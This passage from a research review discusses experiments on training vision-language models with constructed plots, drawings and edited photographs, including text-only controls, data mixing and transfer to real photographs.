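The blind control learned the layout, which rules out format familiarity as the main source of the gain. But the control is weak because only 2% to 4% of its answers were right, even late in training. It earned reward for little besides layout, so it had little chance to improve at anything else, visual or not.

Another control avoids this problem. Ye and colleagues kept the plots and added a written description of each one to the prompt. A larger model had written the descriptions without seeing the questions. From the description alone, the untrained model could answer 58% of the questions about described points in 8-point plots and 44.5% in 12-point plots. Training otherwise stayed the same, and by step 30 the model answered 97% to 99% of the training questions correctly, as many as with the plots alone.

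Training on plots with descriptions raised accuracy on 20-point plots without descriptions by only 12.0 percentage points, compared with 32.3 for training on the plots alone. The added text thus removed nearly two thirds of the gain. Part of the gap could arise because the test looks unfamiliar without descriptions. When the researchers supplied descriptions at test, the three runs trained with them scored 61% to 65.5%. This closed almost half of the gap, but all three still scored below every model trained and tested on the plots alone.

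Ye and colleagues conclude that this model learned to read the caption, but it must have learned something else too, since its accuracy without captions also rose. The two kinds of run earned almost the same reward, so the reward alone could not have shown which model was learning more from the images. VETO tries to prevent learning from text by constraining the model's weights. Here, removing helpful text from the prompt had a similar effect.

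### The learning curves

These are the scores on described points in a separate set of plots that Ye and colleagues used to track progress:

| Step | 7B, 8 points (%) | 7B, 20 points (%) | 3B, 8 points (%) | 3B, 20 points (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.0 | 47.0 | 33.0 | 24.5 |
| 10 | 87.0 | 67.5 | 47.5 | 32.0 |
| 20 | 94.5 | 76.0 | 75.0 | 46.5 |
| 30 | 96.5 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 54.5 |
| 100 | 100.0 | 91.0 | not run | not run |

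The 7B model made most of its gain on 8-point plots in the first ten steps. The copy trained on grey canvases gained only 3 points on the same plots in 30 steps, which suggests that the 7B model was not just learning the answer format, even though such a fast gain could look that way.

On 8-point plots, the 3B model took about 30 steps to reach the level the 7B model had reached at step 10, and it remained further behind on 20-point plots. It started with fewer right answers, so more of its groups of five answers were probably all wrong at first. That may explain the slow start, but the 3B model was trained only once.

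The 7B model's accuracy on 12- and 20-point plots kept rising through step 75, long after its reward passed 0.97 at step 13, but that reward can overstate how accurate its answers were. Layout earns half of the reward, so a reward of 0.97 with perfect layout means that 94% of answers are right. Half of the questions ask only for a label, which is easier. If the model got all of those right, its accuracy on the coordinate questions would be about 88%, which leaves room for improvement. The 20-point plots are also harder than any the model was rewarded on.

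### Mixing in ordinary questions

Few people want a model that only reads plots. Ye and colleagues therefore mixed the constructed questions with ordinary ones from ViRL39K, keeping the total at 7,200 question presentations over 30 steps. Each row after the first is one training run:

| Constructed share | Gain on described points, 20-point plots | Named-point pairs solved (%) | New ViRL39K questions (%) |
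|---|---|---|---|
| untrained model | | 76.8 | 50.9 |
| none | −1.0 | 79.7 | 54.8 |
| one third | +27.5 | 90.8 | 51.9 |
| two thirds | +27.0 | 92.7 | 52.2 |
| all | +33.0 | 93.0 | 41.9 |

The model learned nothing about finding described points from ordinary questions alone. When constructed questions made up a third of the training data, the model gained 83% as much as when they made up all of it. The ordinary questions didn't seem to interfere with learning. After the same number of constructed questions, the model trained on the mixture scored 74.5% on 20-point plots, compared with 67.5% for the model trained only on constructed questions, though the mixture model had also trained for three times as many steps.

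Training on constructed questions alone lowered accuracy on ViRL39K's multiple-choice questions from 64.0% to 32.5%, while the other three runs scored 65% to 66%. Accuracy also fell from 68.2% to 53.2% on MathVista and from 53.6% to 45.7% on BLINK. On ViRL39K questions with numeric or free-text answers, the model stayed within 5 points of the other runs. The multiple-choice drop may therefore be mostly due to the model no longer answering with a letter, since none of the constructed questions has options.

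Training on the one-third mixture avoided this loss, but it raised the score on new ViRL39K questions by only 1 point over the untrained model, compared with 3.9 points for training on ordinary questions alone.

### Questions that need several steps

Reading a plot takes one image and one sentence. In *CRIT*, Sung, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tried to make both the image and the text necessary for longer chains of reasoning. One question asks for the colour of the object that symbolises the concept a student named Elara Myles studies. According to the text, she studies digital autonomy, and a laptop symbolises it. A photograph shows a silver laptop.

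To build such questions, they started from photographs that people had annotated with lists of objects, attributes and relations. A language model invented further facts to link the objects and wrote passages that mention only those invented facts and links. The researchers then picked a chain of facts that ends in an image, and the language model turned the chain into a question. They used similar methods for video frames and scientific papers. Finally, three language models tried each question with only the text facts or only the image facts, and the researchers dropped the question if all three succeeded. This rule is lenient, like the blind filter in Shin and colleagues' video study.

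They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 269,000 of these questions. The scores count answers that exactly match the key, either after step-by-step reasoning or given directly:

| Source of the images | Reasoning, before (%) | Reasoning, after (%) | Direct, before (%) | Direct, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| photographs | 28.3 | 58.6 | 27.7 | 61.0 |
| video frames | 24.0 | 38.8 | 35.0 | 38.8 |
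| scientific papers | 6.8 | 15.9 | 11.0 | 14.4 |

Fine-tuning doubled accuracy on photographs, whether the model was asked to reason aloud or answer directly. On video frames, accuracy rose 14.8 points when the model reasoned aloud but only 3.8 when it answered directly. Much of the larger gain may therefore reflect how badly the model reasoned aloud before fine-tuning, rather than a new ability to combine text and video. The fine-tuned model still gets about 85% of the questions on papers wrong.

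Sung and colleagues do not report testing a fine-tuned model without images or training one without them. They did test GPT-4o without fine-tuning, and its accuracy on the new benchmark fell from 28.0% to 10.5% when they removed the images. A fine-tuned model could do much better without images. It might learn to follow the text as far as the laptop and then guess a common colour for laptops, which would be an improvement in reading but not in using the image. The photographs have annotated attributes, so it should be possible to pair many of them with another photograph in which the same kind of object has a different colour.

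The transfer results have a better control. Sung and colleagues trained another model, Idefics2-8B, on a general collection called Mantis-Instruct, either alone or with one of two additions. One addition was the new data, and the other was the same number of simpler questions from SPIQA, a dataset about scientific papers. The tests use different measures, and on each a higher score is better:

| Training | SPIQA (METEOR) | VEGA (ROUGE-L) | MMQA (exact match) | FCMR (F1) |
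|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.1 | 31.4 | 27.4 | 40.5 |
| Mantis-Instruct | 3.6 | 29.5 | 27.3 | 44.9 |
| with the new data | 10.5 | 35.1 | 30.0 | 50.5 |
| with SPIQA questions | 10.0 | 28.4 | 29.2 | 47.5 |

Training on the new data gives higher scores than training on the SPIQA questions in every column, but the difference is large only on VEGA, another test about scientific papers. GPT-4o scores as well on VEGA without the images (40.3) as with them (40.1), so a higher score there is weak evidence that a model combines text and images. On SPIQA, METEOR measures overlap with the wording of a reference answer, and a starting score near 1 suggests that the model's replies before training had the wrong form. The 3-point lead on FCMR, a set of questions about financial reports, is more relevant, though some of it could come from better reading of the text.

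### From plots to photographs

The improvement on coordinate plots was large but narrow. On a separate test with marked points in a different style of plot, pair accuracy rose from 67.3% to only 70.7% and 72.7% in two 100-step runs. The one-third mixture raised the score on BLINK, which includes many photographs, by about 1 point. In four set-ups, a second set of constructed pairs improved the reading of marked values by 15 to 23 points but did not help the model find named points.

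Because the encoder was frozen, it produced the same vectors for each plot before and after training, so the improvement came from how the language model used them. This kind of training may also be limited by what the encoder captures. Its vectors for a clean plot probably contain the position of every point, but it may already have lost the detail needed to answer a question about a cluttered photograph.

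Rizzoli, Alghisi and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Stimuli, Real Gains*, tested transfer from drawings to photographs directly. They trained models on 1,296 images of a single coloured shape on a black background, each with a question about which of nine regions the shape was in. Every position was equally common, so no fixed answer would pay off. They then asked the same kind of question about objects in COCO photographs:

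| Model | Gain on new drawings | Photographs, before (%) | Photographs, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | +58 | 30 | 43 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | +33 | 45 | 65 |
| Molmo | +34 | 37 | 58 |
| Qwen2-VL | +38 | 39 | 60 |
| CLIP | +88 | 22 | 22 |

Training on the drawings clearly improved four of the models on photographs, though they still got 35% to 57% of the questions wrong. CLIP reached 100% on the drawings but did not improve on photographs.

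About 130 drawings were enough for most of the transfer. Before training, the models often answered "top" or "bottom" for objects at middle height. They may already have been able to see where the object was and needed only a few examples to learn where each region begins. Rizzoli and colleagues don't report a blind control, although the balanced positions make a text shortcut unlikely.

The computer-generated training pictures in *VisionFoundry* (Zhou, Yin and colleagues, 2026) are closer to photographs. A language model wrote questions, answers and image descriptions for ten visual skills, an image generator made the pictures, and another model checked that each picture matched its answer. After supervised training on 10,000 of these questions, Qwen2.5-VL-3B improved from 66.0% to 76.5% on the 3D part of CV-Bench and from 35.3% to 42.0% on MMVP, which uses pairs of similar photographs.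 With reinforcement learning instead of supervised training, it reached 46.0% on MMVP. Its score on BLINK stayed flat.

In MMVP, each pair of photographs has the same question but opposite answers, so a text shortcut can't earn any points. But the test has only 150 pairs, and the supervised gain amounts to 10 of them. Learning the format may explain some of the other results, such as MiMo-VL-7B's rise from 50.5% to 81.6% on MMBench after the same short training in perception. Without comparison copies trained on the text alone, it's hard to say how much any of these models learned from the pictures.

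A closer equivalent of the K8 experiment would need pairs of photographs that differ in one fact. For questions about left and right, mirroring the photograph is enough, as *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does. For most other questions, someone has to find or make the second image, and Goyal and colleagues' workers could not always find one. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) uses an image model to change an animal's number of legs, the direction an object faces or the position of one object relative to another. It reports that unambiguous edits are hard to produce, which matters because a failed edit leaves a wrong label in the training data.

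Editing can also introduce its own shortcut. If every three-legged dog comes from an image editor and every four-legged one from a camera, a model can learn to detect traces of the editor instead of counting legs. Ye and colleagues checked their plots for such traces by training simple classifiers to tell the two versions apart. On the 20-point test plots, the classifiers did little better than chance. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* deals with the problem by running the ordinary photographs through the same image model as the edited ones, so that both kinds carry its traces.
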